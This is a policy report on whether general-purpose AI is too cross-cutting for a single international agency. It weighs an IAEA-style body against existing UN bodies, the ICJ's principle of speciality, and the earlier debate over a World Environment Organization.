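# Whether general-purpose AI is too cross-cutting for a single specialized agency

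## The question and the terms it uses

General-purpose AI is AI that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into products in almost any sector. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Their spread has given governments an institutional problem, because trade, security, health, labor and human rights each have their own international bodies, and AI now affects the work of all of them.

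Since 2023, scholars, politicians and the heads of AI companies have suggested creating a new international agency for AI. Their usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Critics argue that AI is too cross-cutting for an agency of that kind because, unlike atomic energy, it is less a field of its own than something used in every field. Defenders reply that catastrophic risk from the most capable models is a narrow enough part of the subject for a single agency to oversee.

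### One model in three workplaces

Developers make a general-purpose model by training it on large amounts of text, images and computer code. Training fixes billions of numerical settings that determine how the model responds, and these settings don't tie it to one line of work. A company might sell access to the same model to a clinic, a hiring office and a weapons program. The clinic enters a patient's notes and asks for possible diagnoses. The hiring office uses the model to rank four hundred applications for a warehouse job. The weapons program connects it to satellite images and intercepted messages and asks for a list of likely targets. All three use a model with identical settings, but with different instructions, data and surrounding software, and different people answer for the result.

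Policy writers call the building and release of a model "upstream" and its use in a particular product, sector or act "downstream". A tendency to state falsehoods with confidence arises upstream, and the developer can reduce it for all customers at once. Whether the remaining errors are tolerable is a downstream question. A missed tumor, an applicant marked down for a foreign surname and a strike on the wrong house fall under different laws, and different experts judge them. The World Health Organization, for example, has much to contribute on the tumor but very little on the strike. Much of the disagreement about an AI agency depends on whether a writer is considering upstream or downstream issues.

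Three more terms apply to the upstream end. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models count changes as AI improves. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large and hard-to-reverse harm, such as from mass-casualty weapons made with AI help or loss of human control over AI. A compute threshold is a rule that applies to models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Regulators can check that number more easily than they can agree on which models are "most capable."

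### Agencies and mandates

An international agency is an organization that states create by agreement, fund and govern together, with a permanent staff. Its founding text gives it a mandate, which sets out the tasks it is to perform and the powers it may use. The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has separate articles on objectives, functions, safeguards, finance, relations with other organizations and amendment. The functions are quite specific. According to the copy reproduced by PNNL, a US national laboratory, the agency is to control the use of "special fissionable materials received by the Agency" so that they serve only peaceful purposes, allocate its resources with the needs of poorer regions in mind, and report each year to the UN General Assembly.

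A mandate therefore has a subject and a set of powers, which can vary separately. One body might study every use of AI but only publish its findings. Another might deal with a few dozen models and have the right to inspect the data centers that train them. Whether an AI agency would intrude on other bodies depends on its powers as well as its subject. An agency with a wide subject and weak powers would hardly threaten them, but one that licensed medical software would immediately conflict with health regulators.

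The phrase "specialized agency" has a precise meaning in UN law. Under Article 57 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the UN System Chief Executives Board's *The Constitutional Background*, a specialized agency is a body that governments set up by agreement among themselves. It has wide international responsibilities, defined in its basic instrument, in "economic, social, cultural, educational, health, and related fields", and a formal relationship with the UN. Under Article 63, in the United Nations text, the Economic and Social Council, the UN organ for those fields, may set the terms of that relationship in an agreement with the agency. The World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization are specialized agencies in this sense.

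The IAEA is not a specialized agency. The IAEA's *United Nations system* describes it as an "autonomous international organization within the United Nations system", and its link to the UN was set up differently. Under a General Assembly resolution passed in January 1957, an advisory committee on the peaceful uses of atomic energy negotiated terms with the new agency's Preparatory Commission (United Nations, 1957). Under the resulting agreement (United Nations, 1957), the IAEA reports to the General Assembly at each regular session and, when appropriate, to the Security Council.

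The difference affects which form would suit an AI body. Article 57 is in Chapter IX of the United Nations Charter, which covers economic and social cooperation, and its list of fields does not mention security. An agency for AI in schools and hospitals could easily be a specialized agency. A body that watched for mass-casualty weapons or loss of control would probably benefit from direct access to the Security Council, as the IAEA has. Most people who write about AI use "specialized agency" loosely, for any international body with one field, and that meaning is enough for the argument over cross-cutting technology.

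A regime complex is a set of overlapping international institutions, none of which has authority over the others. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes a spectrum from a regime complex to a single body. Trade is near the single-body end, with most of its rules under the World Trade Organization. Environmental protection is near the other end, and the paper gives an example of what can go wrong there. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, so a success under one treaty worked against the aims of the climate treaties, and states took decades to amend the protocol.

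### The dilemma

In this report, a "broad agency" is a proposed body responsible for AI in all its uses, and a "narrow agency" is one responsible only for catastrophic risk from frontier AI.

1. General-purpose AI falls within many fields, and most of those fields already have an international body.
2. A broad agency would overreach, because it would take over or duplicate work that belongs to those bodies.
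3. A narrow agency would govern only a slice of AI and would leave most of it ungoverned.
4. Therefore no single specialized agency fits AI.

Both sides accept that AI falls within many fields. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened a UN dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, his speech covered autonomous weapons, child safety, human rights, the power consumption of data centers and access for poorer countries, as Johnson reported in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

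The charge of overreach divides people less neatly. Critics of any single agency rely on it, and so do many defenders of a narrow agency, who give it as their reason for keeping the agency narrow. Supporters of a broad agency have to deny it, either by giving the agency modest powers or by arguing that a coordinating body would help existing agencies more than it would hinder them.

Defenders of a narrow agency concede that it would govern only part of AI. They deny that this is a defect or that everything else would go ungoverned, since health, labor and trade bodies would carry on as before. The IAEA has no authority over coal or wind power, and nobody counts that against its nuclear inspections. To conclude that AI is too cross-cutting for a single agency, a critic must also give a reason why governing only part of it is not enough. Most of the harm might lie outside the agency's remit,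 or catastrophic risk might be so entangled with biology, computer security and military affairs that the remit has no clear boundary. Both claims can be tested against evidence, but neither is among the argument's premises.

The argument also omits some intermediate options. For example, a body could set rules for every general-purpose model upstream and leave all downstream uses alone, which would make it broader than a narrow agency but much less intrusive than a broad one.

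### How the objection arose

An influential early version of this argument appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report by a seventeen-member panel that the computer scientist Peter Stone chaired for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The panel saw the appeal of new institutions that could gather expertise and set standards for AI across many settings, but it rejected the idea. It concluded that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided", because AI has no clear definition ("it isn't any one thing") and the risks differ greatly from one domain to another. The panel preferred separate rules for separate industries, much as US agencies already worked, with the Food and Drug Administration overseeing medical devices and the Federal Aviation Administration overseeing drones.

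Those two reasons are no longer equally strong. In 2016 the panel found no "general purpose" AI. It wrote that every application took years of focused research and its own careful construction, so a diagnostic program and a hiring program were separate things with separate makers. Today one model can be used in a clinic, a hiring office and a weapons program, so a regulator who wants a single object to regulate can point to the model. The observation that risks differ by domain has held up much better, because a misdiagnosis and an air strike are still different harms even when the same model is used in both settings.

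The panel discussed a similar problem with software components, which come from different vendors and are largely independent of any application. It thought that holding every component maker to the standards of the most critical uses was neither feasible nor desirable, but it was equally unwilling to allow unregulated components in safety-critical products. A general-purpose model is this type of component on a far larger scale.

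The 2016 statement is limited evidence about an international agency. The panel studied life in a typical North American city, concentrated on US law and left out military uses. It also found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, so it did not weigh the catastrophic risks that others now want a narrow agency to address.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, a follow-up essay in the policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, endorsed the panel's statement but made an exception. It argued that limits on a few specific applications deserved serious attention, above all on weapons that choose their own targets. It also acknowledged that even this narrow part of AI was hard to define. Treaties on landmines or on chemical and biological weapons rely on a fairly clear line between what states may and may not have, while any weapon that runs on software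 has some degree of autonomy.

In 2020, Cihon and colleagues called the AI100 objection "important but not entirely convincing". They pointed out that energy and the environment are also hard to define, yet many countries have a ministry for each. The comparison is of limited help because a cabinet can settle disputes between national ministries, but international agencies have no cabinet above them. They also cite the environment as a subject that states have split among many international bodies. Their stronger reply is that an agency need not cover everything called AI. It could take a group of linked issues, such as cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons and machines that outperform people at every task, or govern an input such as large-scale computing hardware. The proposal for a narrow agency follows this reply.

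Calls for an "IAEA for AI", modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, became common in 2023, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed an international authority for the most powerful systems. Within a year, enthusiasm had faded. A 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, argued that the realistic prospect was a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions, and the UN's advisory body on AI did not recommend creating an agency.

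The idea came back in February 2026, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the world may need "something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*). In July, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compared plans that Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagreed about the US government's role.

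### Three questions that often run together

People who argue about an AI agency may be disagreeing about whether AI needs international rules, whether one body should make them, or how wide that body's mandate should be.

Governments disagree widely on the need for rules. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Two months later, Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

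Someone can want rules without wanting a new body to make them. Altman, speaking to the Security Council the day after Trump's speech, asked for international standards, fast and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing them. Existing organizations could in principle handle all of that. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes the US administration as rejecting both binding international rules and new international governance bodies.

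The objection that AI is too cross-cutting for a single agency concerns only the width of the agency's mandate. US opposition could block an agency even if its limits were perfectly drawn, so that opposition is not evidence that good limits are impossible to draw. Proof that frontier models are dangerous would strengthen the case for rules, but it would not settle whether one agency could have a workable scope. The width of the mandate is also separate from the number of member states, which is what Cihon and colleagues mean by "breadth" when they write of a trade-off between "breadth" and "depth". An agency with a very narrow subject could still have every country as a member.

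Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, discussed the breadth of AI in a July 2026 interview with the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The headline, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), translates as "Grossi opposed global control over artificial intelligence", but his answer was less one-sided. He said he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance, and asked how anyone could put everything that happens in Russia, China and the United States into one bag and pretend to govern it. He then called for common criteria and for work with leading AI companies, as the IAEA does with the Russian nuclear company Rosatom, to secure certain minimum guarantees.

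## What existing international bodies already do about AI

General-purpose AI undisputedly falls within many fields, which is one part of the dilemma's first premise. The other part, that most of those fields already have an international body, needs checking field by field, because a body may cover a field but have done little about AI in it, or may have only issued advice that governments can ignore. It also matters whether a rule applies upstream, to the model itself, or only to one downstream use.

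The *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), from the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, is the fullest survey of what UN bodies do about AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, led the working group of more than 40 UN entities that wrote it. The group collected answers from 45 entities and found over 50 laws and other instruments, from binding treaties to toolkits, that apply to AI or to a related field such as data protection, patents or disarmament. It did not assess how well these instruments work, so the total suggests how widely AI reaches across fields but doesn't measure how well it is governed.

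### Trade, health and labor

International trade law is strong, but very little of it is about AI. World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements bind its members, and a member can take a case to a panel if it thinks another has broken an agreement, although the WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019. The main agreements date from the 1990s and limit how governments may treat foreign goods and services. They could apply if a country licensed its own companies' AI models and shut out equivalent foreign ones. A panel would consider the models' safety only if the importing government gave safety as its reason. The WTO's own work on AI is mostly research, such as *Trading with Intelligence* (2024), which places no duties on anyone.

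The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade affects AI indirectly. When governments write technical requirements for products, they must normally base them on relevant international standards, if any exist. A standard for AI in medical scanners may be voluntary for manufacturers, but a government that ignores it may have to defend that choice at the WTO.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has issued only guidance on AI, although it does more than advise in other areas. Its member states have used it to adopt the legally binding International Health Regulations, and it inspects vaccine factories as part of its vaccine approval process. It cannot enforce the results of those inspections, but many countries treat its standards as a minimum. Its AI guidance includes January 2024 recommendations on large multi-modal models, which are general-purpose models that accept several kinds of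 input, such as text and images. The recommendations are addressed to developers as well as to hospitals and health ministries, and they include independent audits after release for models in large-scale use. They address the model itself more directly than most UN work does, but only governments can make them binding.

WHO has also published a framework for testing AI-based medical devices before sale and monitoring them afterwards. Regulators usually classify software as a medical device based on the purpose its maker declares. A company that sells a diagnostic program has to declare a medical purpose, but a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot doesn't, even if doctors routinely ask the chatbot about their patients. The framework could therefore miss some of the most common medical uses of general-purpose AI.

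The International Labour Organization (ILO) adopts conventions that bind the states that ratify them. A committee of experts regularly reviews how those states apply the conventions, and unions and employers can file complaints. These rules need no amendment to cover AI. For example, an employer who turns away women is discriminating whether a manager or a model sorted the applications. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination notes that the ILO's declaration on fundamental rights at work applies to every workplace that AI affects, even in member states that have not ratified all the underlying conventions.

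The ILO's work specifically on AI is less binding. It runs an online observatory on AI and work, and it has been developing labor standards for the platform economy, where software assigns jobs and often sets the pay. A convention on platform work would bind the states that ratified it, and through them the platforms, but not the developers of the AI models those platforms use.

### Human rights

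The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights can investigate, report and advise, but it cannot issue binding orders. In 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously endanger human rights until governments had safeguards in place, but they did not adopt one.

The human rights treaties themselves are binding, and they too apply to new technology without amendment. In 2019, for example, the Committee on the Rights of the Child issued guidelines encouraging states to extend their laws on child sexual abuse material to images of children who do not exist. As the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination points out, the guidelines never mention AI but are directly relevant to deepfakes. They cover the image and the people who make or share it, but not how a developer trained the model that generated it.

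The most ambitious attempt at new law comes from outside the UN. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, has written a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, but it has not yet taken effect. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members.

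The convention covers the whole life cycle of an AI system, from design to retirement, which would include training. But it excludes national defense entirely, as well as research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer's training run would normally fall under that second exception.

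The convention also lets states choose how to deal with private companies that are not acting for a public authority. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations directly to these companies. The EU will rely on its own AI Act, and Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". A developer could therefore face quite different duties in Norway, the EU and Ukraine under the same treaty.

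### Autonomous weapons

The main international security talks on AI take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular types of weapon through separate protocols, such as the one that bans blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

The parties had discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years when they met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. Halfway through the meeting, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). On November 21 the conference agreed to start developing rules, and experts now have two years to draft a text (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous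 weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026).

It is debatable how much of an advance this was. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and states settled on a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They did not agree on what it should contain or whether it would be legally binding. Supporters of a ban were scathing. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called the result an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, so even a text agreed on time may be voluntary.

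A binding protocol would still apply to weapons and the armed forces that use them. The talks have centered on systems that can select and strike a target without a human operator. A protocol would cover a drone that does this, but it might not cover a general-purpose model that drafts a list of targets for an officer to approve, and it would almost certainly not cover the model's training. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs has a program it describes as "upstream arms control", but this consists of teaching young AI practitioners and others about the risks of misuse.

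International humanitarian law already applies to military uses of AI. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants whatever software they use, and the state and its commanders are responsible for doing so.

### Other agencies and the UN's project count

Several other agencies have a part of the subject:

- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has been discussing how its founding treaty applies to AI safety, and any standards it adopted would bind member states unless they registered disapproval or reported a difference, but would concern aviation.
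- The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which audits states against its shipping standards, has been working on a code for autonomous ships, which again deals with one use.
- ITU writes technical standards, which are voluntary unless national law adopts them, and most of these concern AI in particular products and networks.
- UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 states adopted in 2021, covers every stage from research to disposal, so it does extend to the model, but it is not binding.
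- The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) administers binding copyright treaties, which bear on whether developers may copy protected works to train their models, but not on what the finished models can do.

ITU's output is by far the largest. By March 2026 it had published or was developing over 470 AI standards and related publications, according to its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). Two years earlier it had reported about 220 standards, though the newer figure also includes other publications. ITU's AI work covers subjects such as image compression, speech quality and the management of telephone networks. Newer work on security threats and identity management for AI agents is closer to general-purpose AI, because companies usually build agents on general-purpose models.

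ITU also compiles the UN's list of its own AI projects, which grew from 406 in 2023 to 729 in 2024, according to UN DESA's *UN Activities on AI Report 2024*. In December 2025 the list became the basis for the UN AI Resource Hub, a searchable website that covers 55 UN entities. By March 2026 the site listed more than 800 projects.

That number is weaker evidence for the premise than it appears, because many of the projects use AI rather than govern it. ITU's *UN working group launches new AI resource hub* gives five examples of the site's contents, none of which sets rules for anyone else. The World Food Programme uses AI to estimate where diets lack vitamins and minerals, UNICEF uses it to help people with speech impairments communicate, and WIPO uses it to transcribe meetings. The other two are a study that monitors mines from satellite images and a project that finds people without an internet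 connection.

The list of participants has the same limitation. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* has a chapter on the UN Joint Staff Pension Fund but none on ICAO, though ICAO has much more power to set rules. The inventory is good evidence that AI is useful in almost every field the UN works in. Following one model through several uses shows more about who has authority over AI.

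### One model and four jurisdictions

Suppose the three customers in the earlier example are in different countries, and the developer is in a fourth. A hospital uses the model to read scans, a supermarket chain uses it to rank job applicants, and a manufacturer builds it into a drone that chooses its own targets. The model has a flaw from training that makes it give a confident answer when its information is incomplete, instead of indicating that the answer is uncertain.

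The flaw has a different effect in each place. At the hospital, the model classifies a blurred scan as normal, and a patient's tumor goes untreated. At the supermarket chain, it gives low scores to applicants with gaps in their work history, many of them women who took time off to raise children. On the drone, it mistakes a half-hidden tractor for a rocket launcher.

WHO could advise the hospital's government on how to test such software, but the national medical regulator would decide whether the hospital could keep using it. The hiring case would concern the ILO if the country had ratified its convention on discrimination at work. It could also come before the UN committee on discrimination against women, since the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination suggests that biased hiring systems may fall under that committee's convention. Either body would ask what the state had done to protect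 the applicants. Humanitarian law would apply to the strike, as would the new instrument on autonomous weapons if states ever agree on one. The WTO would be involved only if one of the buyers' governments restricted the model and the developer's government objected.

In the table, "standing" means that a body's mandate entitles it to address the matter, even if only by giving advice.

| Stage | International body with standing | What it can do |
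|---|---|---|
| Sale across borders | WTO | Hear disputes between governments over trade restrictions |
| Diagnosis | WHO | Advise health ministries and medical regulators |
| Hiring | ILO and UN human rights committees | Review whether states meet their treaty duties |
| Drone targeting | Parties to the conventional weapons treaty | Draft rules by consensus |
| Training of the model | None with power over the developer | None can order tests or changes |

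The last row needs some qualification, because UNESCO's recommendation covers research and development, WHO has advice for developers, and copyright treaties affect what training data developers may use. But UNESCO and WHO can only recommend, and copyright law would not help with this flaw, which could arise even if the developer had paid for all its training data. No body in the table could require the developer to disclose how it trained the model, submit the model for testing or correct it.

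They would also be unlikely to discover that the three failures had a common cause. The hospital would report to a medical regulator, the army might classify the incident, and the rejected applicants would probably never learn why they had been rejected. In 2024 the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination found voluntary efforts to monitor AI incidents but no internationally coordinated channel for redress when AI causes harm. National authorities could do more, particularly in the developer's home country, and the EU's AI Act places duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models. But these powers belong to individual governments and one regional union, so they do not show that an international body already has the job.

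### How far the premise holds

Drawing on their survey, the UN agencies call AI "horizontal, transversal and cross-sectoral" in the white paper and recommend building on existing mandates through a "network of networks", in which each agency contributes its own experts and contacts. They argue that rules for particular sectors are easier to agree on, citing the treaties on the ozone layer and on tobacco, which succeeded partly because they dealt with specific things such as refrigerator chemicals and smoking in public places. They also doubt that inspection on the model of the IAEA, ICAO or IMO would transfer easily to AI, because countries disagree about what counts as safe and because AI systems are more dispersed than aircraft, ships or nuclear material.

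The agencies have an interest in this conclusion, since it leaves their mandates intact and supports requests for more staff and money. That doesn't make it wrong, and they do have expertise in health, labor and aviation that a new body would take years to acquire. But the ozone and tobacco examples support choosing a well-defined subject, which need not match the boundaries of an existing agency.

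The white paper also contains evidence against relying on existing mandates alone. It finds a case for globally coordinated minimum safety standards and certification. It says certification is likely to differ by sector and that general-purpose systems in particular will require agencies to work together. It says only that the UN's role in addressing the existential risks of AI and complex AI-driven attacks on states needs further deliberation. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by outside experts whom the Secretary-General appointed to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, says more directly that many UN entities touch on AI governance but none covers it comprehensively, because their mandates are specific.

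So the premise holds well for the uses of AI. All five fields have an international body or forum that has taken up the subject, though most of the new output is voluntary and most of the binding law predates the technology. The premise doesn't hold for building the models. The UN has principles and advice on this, and the one treaty written for AI has not taken effect and largely exempts systems still in development. A new agency that regulated diagnosis or hiring would join others already working in those fields, but no existing international body has the task of testing models before release.

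## Why an agency for all of AI might overreach

A broad agency would be responsible for AI models and for their use in diagnosis, hiring and targeting, and other international bodies already work in most of those fields. Critics call this overreach, a word that covers four separate problems. The agency might lack the legal right to act in some fields, or the expertise to act well. It might clash with the bodies that already hold the mandate. It might also cover so many subjects and countries that its members would agree only to weak rules.

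### The case for several institutions

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) gives three reasons for dividing AI governance among several institutions. First, governments need to make progress on several goals at once, such as understanding the science, widening access and restraining military use, and separate bodies can work on these in parallel. Second, each body can have the members that suit its task, whether every country, a small group of allies, or companies alongside governments. Third, a loose set of institutions can begin with voluntary principles, while treaties take years to negotiate and are not achievable for many AI issues in the near term.

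The first two reasons count against a broad agency in particular, because it would have one agenda and one membership for every issue. The third counts against any agency that needs a treaty, however narrow its subject. Klein and Patrick admit that their preferred arrangement has drawbacks. With nobody in charge, institutions may leave gaps or duplicate each other's work, and a government that dislikes one forum can move to another or set up a rival. They expect this especially between the United States and China.

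In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil doubts that one agency could handle such varied risks well. Autonomous weapons are a matter for arms control, facial recognition raises human rights questions, and the lack of AI capacity in poorer countries is a development problem. He proposes that the UN start AI initiatives inside its existing agencies. He opposes a global agency "without a specific mandate", but accepts that some problems may eventually need new institutions.

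A third argument draws on the internet, which has no central governing body. A loose group of organizations maintains the standards that let networks exchange traffic, and governments play a limited part. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, want AI governance to work in a similar way, with many forums running in parallel so that the failure of one does not stop the rest. They concede that the internet also spread harmful information and that engineers had to add security and privacy later. Duplication also protects only the work that somebody is already doing, and nobody yet tests models before release at the international level.

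Speaking to RIA Novosti, Rafael Grossi objected to putting AI "in one bag". His objection carries some weight because he runs the International Atomic Energy Agency, which others want to copy for AI. But he was objecting to grouping countries together, not fields such as health and labor. He describes the difficulty of tracking AI development around the world, which a narrow agency would also face. The minimum guarantees he would seek from companies are fairly close to what defenders of a narrow agency want.

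Most of the proposals that provoked this criticism were for something narrower than an agency covering all of AI. As the Carnegie Endowment paper notes, OpenAI's founders wanted an IAEA for "superintelligence efforts". They had no plan for a global regulator of applications such as hiring software. A broad agency is still worth examining, partly because a body that states set up to monitor a few models might later try to expand its remit.

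### What the law allows

International law has a rule against that kind of expansion, called the principle of speciality. Unlike a state, which may act on any subject, an international organization has only the powers that its member states gave it, for the purposes they had in mind. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied the principle to a specialized agency in *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996).

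In May 1993, WHO's assembly voted to ask the International Court of Justice whether, given the effects on health and the environment, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including WHO's constitution. WHO's legal counsel had repeatedly warned that the organization was not competent to ask this, according to the United Nations' summary of the case, *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996). A specialized agency may request an opinion only on a legal question that arises within the scope of its activities. The Court found that this question did not, and it declined to answer by eleven votes to three.

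The judges began with the 22 functions listed in WHO's constitution, which they read as allowing WHO to deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and to take preventive measures to protect people. But none of the functions depended on whether using the weapons was legal, since a burn victim needs the same treatment either way. The judges also considered implied powers, which an organization has because it needs them to do its job, even though no text expressly grants them. They concluded that judging the legality of weapons was not one of these powers. WHO's own experts had made a similar distinction in 1987. They called the prevention of nuclear war the only remedy for its health effects, but said it was not for them to outline the political steps.

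The Court also relied on the division of work within the UN system. The UN has general powers and the specialized agencies have powers in their own sectors, so WHO's responsibilities "cannot encroach" on those of other parts of the system. Questions about the use of force, arms regulation and disarmament belong to the UN itself. The judges reasoned that the idea of a specialized agency would lose almost all its meaning if an agency could address the legality of using a weapon just by showing that the weapon could affect its objectives.

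Three judges dissented. Christopher Weeramantry argued that planning and prevention are part of any health authority's work, and that a country hit by a nuclear weapon would have to turn to WHO because its own health services would have collapsed. Mohamed Shahabuddeen thought the majority had misread the question, which he took to be about members' duties under WHO's constitution. Some legal scholars consider the ruling a backward step and others think it correct, according to *Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ*. It adds that the refusal mattered little to the Court, which could still address the legality of nuclear weapons because the General Assembly had sent it a similar question.

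The principle constrains existing agencies. WHO may advise on a model that misreads scans, but it could not take up the legality of AI weapons on the ground that they injure people. A new agency would have much more freedom, because its own founding treaty would set its limits and states could draft those limits broadly. The main exception is military AI. After the 1996 opinion, a specialized agency for AI would have great difficulty claiming authority over weapons. States that wanted an AI agency to have that authority would need to give it another legal form, perhaps one like the IAEA's.

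The principle could even protect other bodies from an AI agency. AI is used in so many activities that an ambitious director could claim a connection with almost anything, but under the Court's reasoning a connection alone would not give the agency authority. An agency with a mandate to make models safe could examine the model that ranked the job applicants, but it could not decide what counts as discrimination.

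This protection is slow and incomplete. An organization is the first to decide what its jurisdiction covers, and most of the states voting in WHO's assembly supported the request. The Court answered more than three years after that vote, and its answer was only advisory. States worried about overreach would do better to define the agency's field at the start than to rely on judges later.

### Two kinds of expertise

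A broad agency would have to judge whether a diagnostic model misses too many tumors, whether a hiring model breaks labor law and whether a drone can distinguish a tractor from a rocket launcher. Kerry and colleagues argue that no single body will have the capacity to handle AI's challenges unless it works closely with industry, universities and civil society.

Cihon and colleagues see the opposite problem when each international body runs its own AI program. Each must hire machine learning specialists, who are in high demand, and scattered meetings make participation expensive for civil society groups. A central body could pool the specialists and hold fewer meetings.

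These arguments are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. To find out why a model gives confident answers when its information is incomplete, an evaluator needs access to the model and an understanding of how developers train it. Hospitals, employers and armies could all use the result. To decide how many missed tumors are tolerable, a regulator needs to know how often radiologists miss them and what happens to those patients, which doesn't help anyone regulate hiring. Pooling therefore makes sense for knowledge about models, but most knowledge about their uses is better left with the regulators of each field.

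A broad agency could try to employ both kinds of expert. The European Union governs a huge range of subjects, and Oberthür and Gehring explain in *Reforming International Environmental Governance* that it leaves most decisions to specialized bodies so that nobody has to negotiate about everything at once. An AI agency could likewise have divisions for medicine, work and weapons. But its medical division would need many of the same skills as WHO and the national regulators, and would judge the same products. With enough money, the agency could acquire this expertise, but it would then be competing with bodies that already have it.

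### The dispute over a World Environment Organization

Governments and scholars had a similar argument about the environment around 2000. Like AI, the environment is connected with farming, energy, transport and trade. States had dealt with it through more than 300 separate multilateral agreements and a small UN program, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Several politicians, including the French prime minister Lionel Jospin, wanted a single World Environment Organization.

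Biermann and Simonis (2000), in *Institutional Reform of International Environmental Policy*, supported the idea because the separate agreements could work against each other. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change gave countries credit for forests that absorb carbon dioxide. Biermann and Simonis warned that a country might clear an old, species-rich forest, plant fast-growing trees and count this as climate protection, which would defeat the purpose of the biodiversity treaty. They proposed merging UNEP, some other bodies and the larger treaty secretariats into one organization, perhaps modeled on WHO, with no power to punish states.

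The opponents' arguments against a world environment agency would apply almost unchanged to a broad AI agency. Juma wrote in *Stunting Green Progress* that environmental problems cut across sectors, so a world agency "would need to cover every conceivable human activity" and would be too cumbersome to work. In a longer article, *The Perils of Centralizing Global Environmental Governance* (2000), Juma predicted that the agency would add a layer of bureaucracy without replacing anything.

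von Moltke (2001), in *The Organization of the Impossible*, expected fierce turf battles and cited UNEP's own experience. If any subject belonged with UNEP, he thought, it was climate change, yet governments created a separate scientific panel and a separate treaty secretariat, partly because they feared a powerful environmental agency. Later that year, von Moltke (2001), in *Whither MEAs?*, argued that a single organization would probably be too unwieldy to be effective. If it did prove effective, it would have more power over national economies than any other international body, and countries would resent it as coercive.

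Von Moltke had also answered Cihon and colleagues' comparison with national ministries two decades earlier. Von Moltke wrote that most countries had a ministry with "environment" in its name, but none had a ministry that was really in charge of the environment, because such a ministry would control all the others. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency administered six major laws, but the Interior Department managed federal lands, the State Department handled environmental diplomacy, and another agency took the lead on oceans.

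The ministries show that an agency can be named for a broad subject if its tasks are limited. They are a good precedent for an AI agency with a short list of duties in several fields, but they don't support giving an agency authority over every use of AI.

In one respect, AI is harder to put under a single agency than the environment. Biermann and Simonis wanted to merge bodies that existed mainly for environmental purposes. Merging WHO or the ILO into an AI agency would not be sensible, because AI is only a small part of their work. The agency would therefore have to share their fields with them permanently. Even Biermann and Simonis left the much larger UN Development Programme out of their plan, in part because they anticipated resistance. The programme's former head, James Gustave Speth, favored a world environment organization but opposed merging the programme with it.

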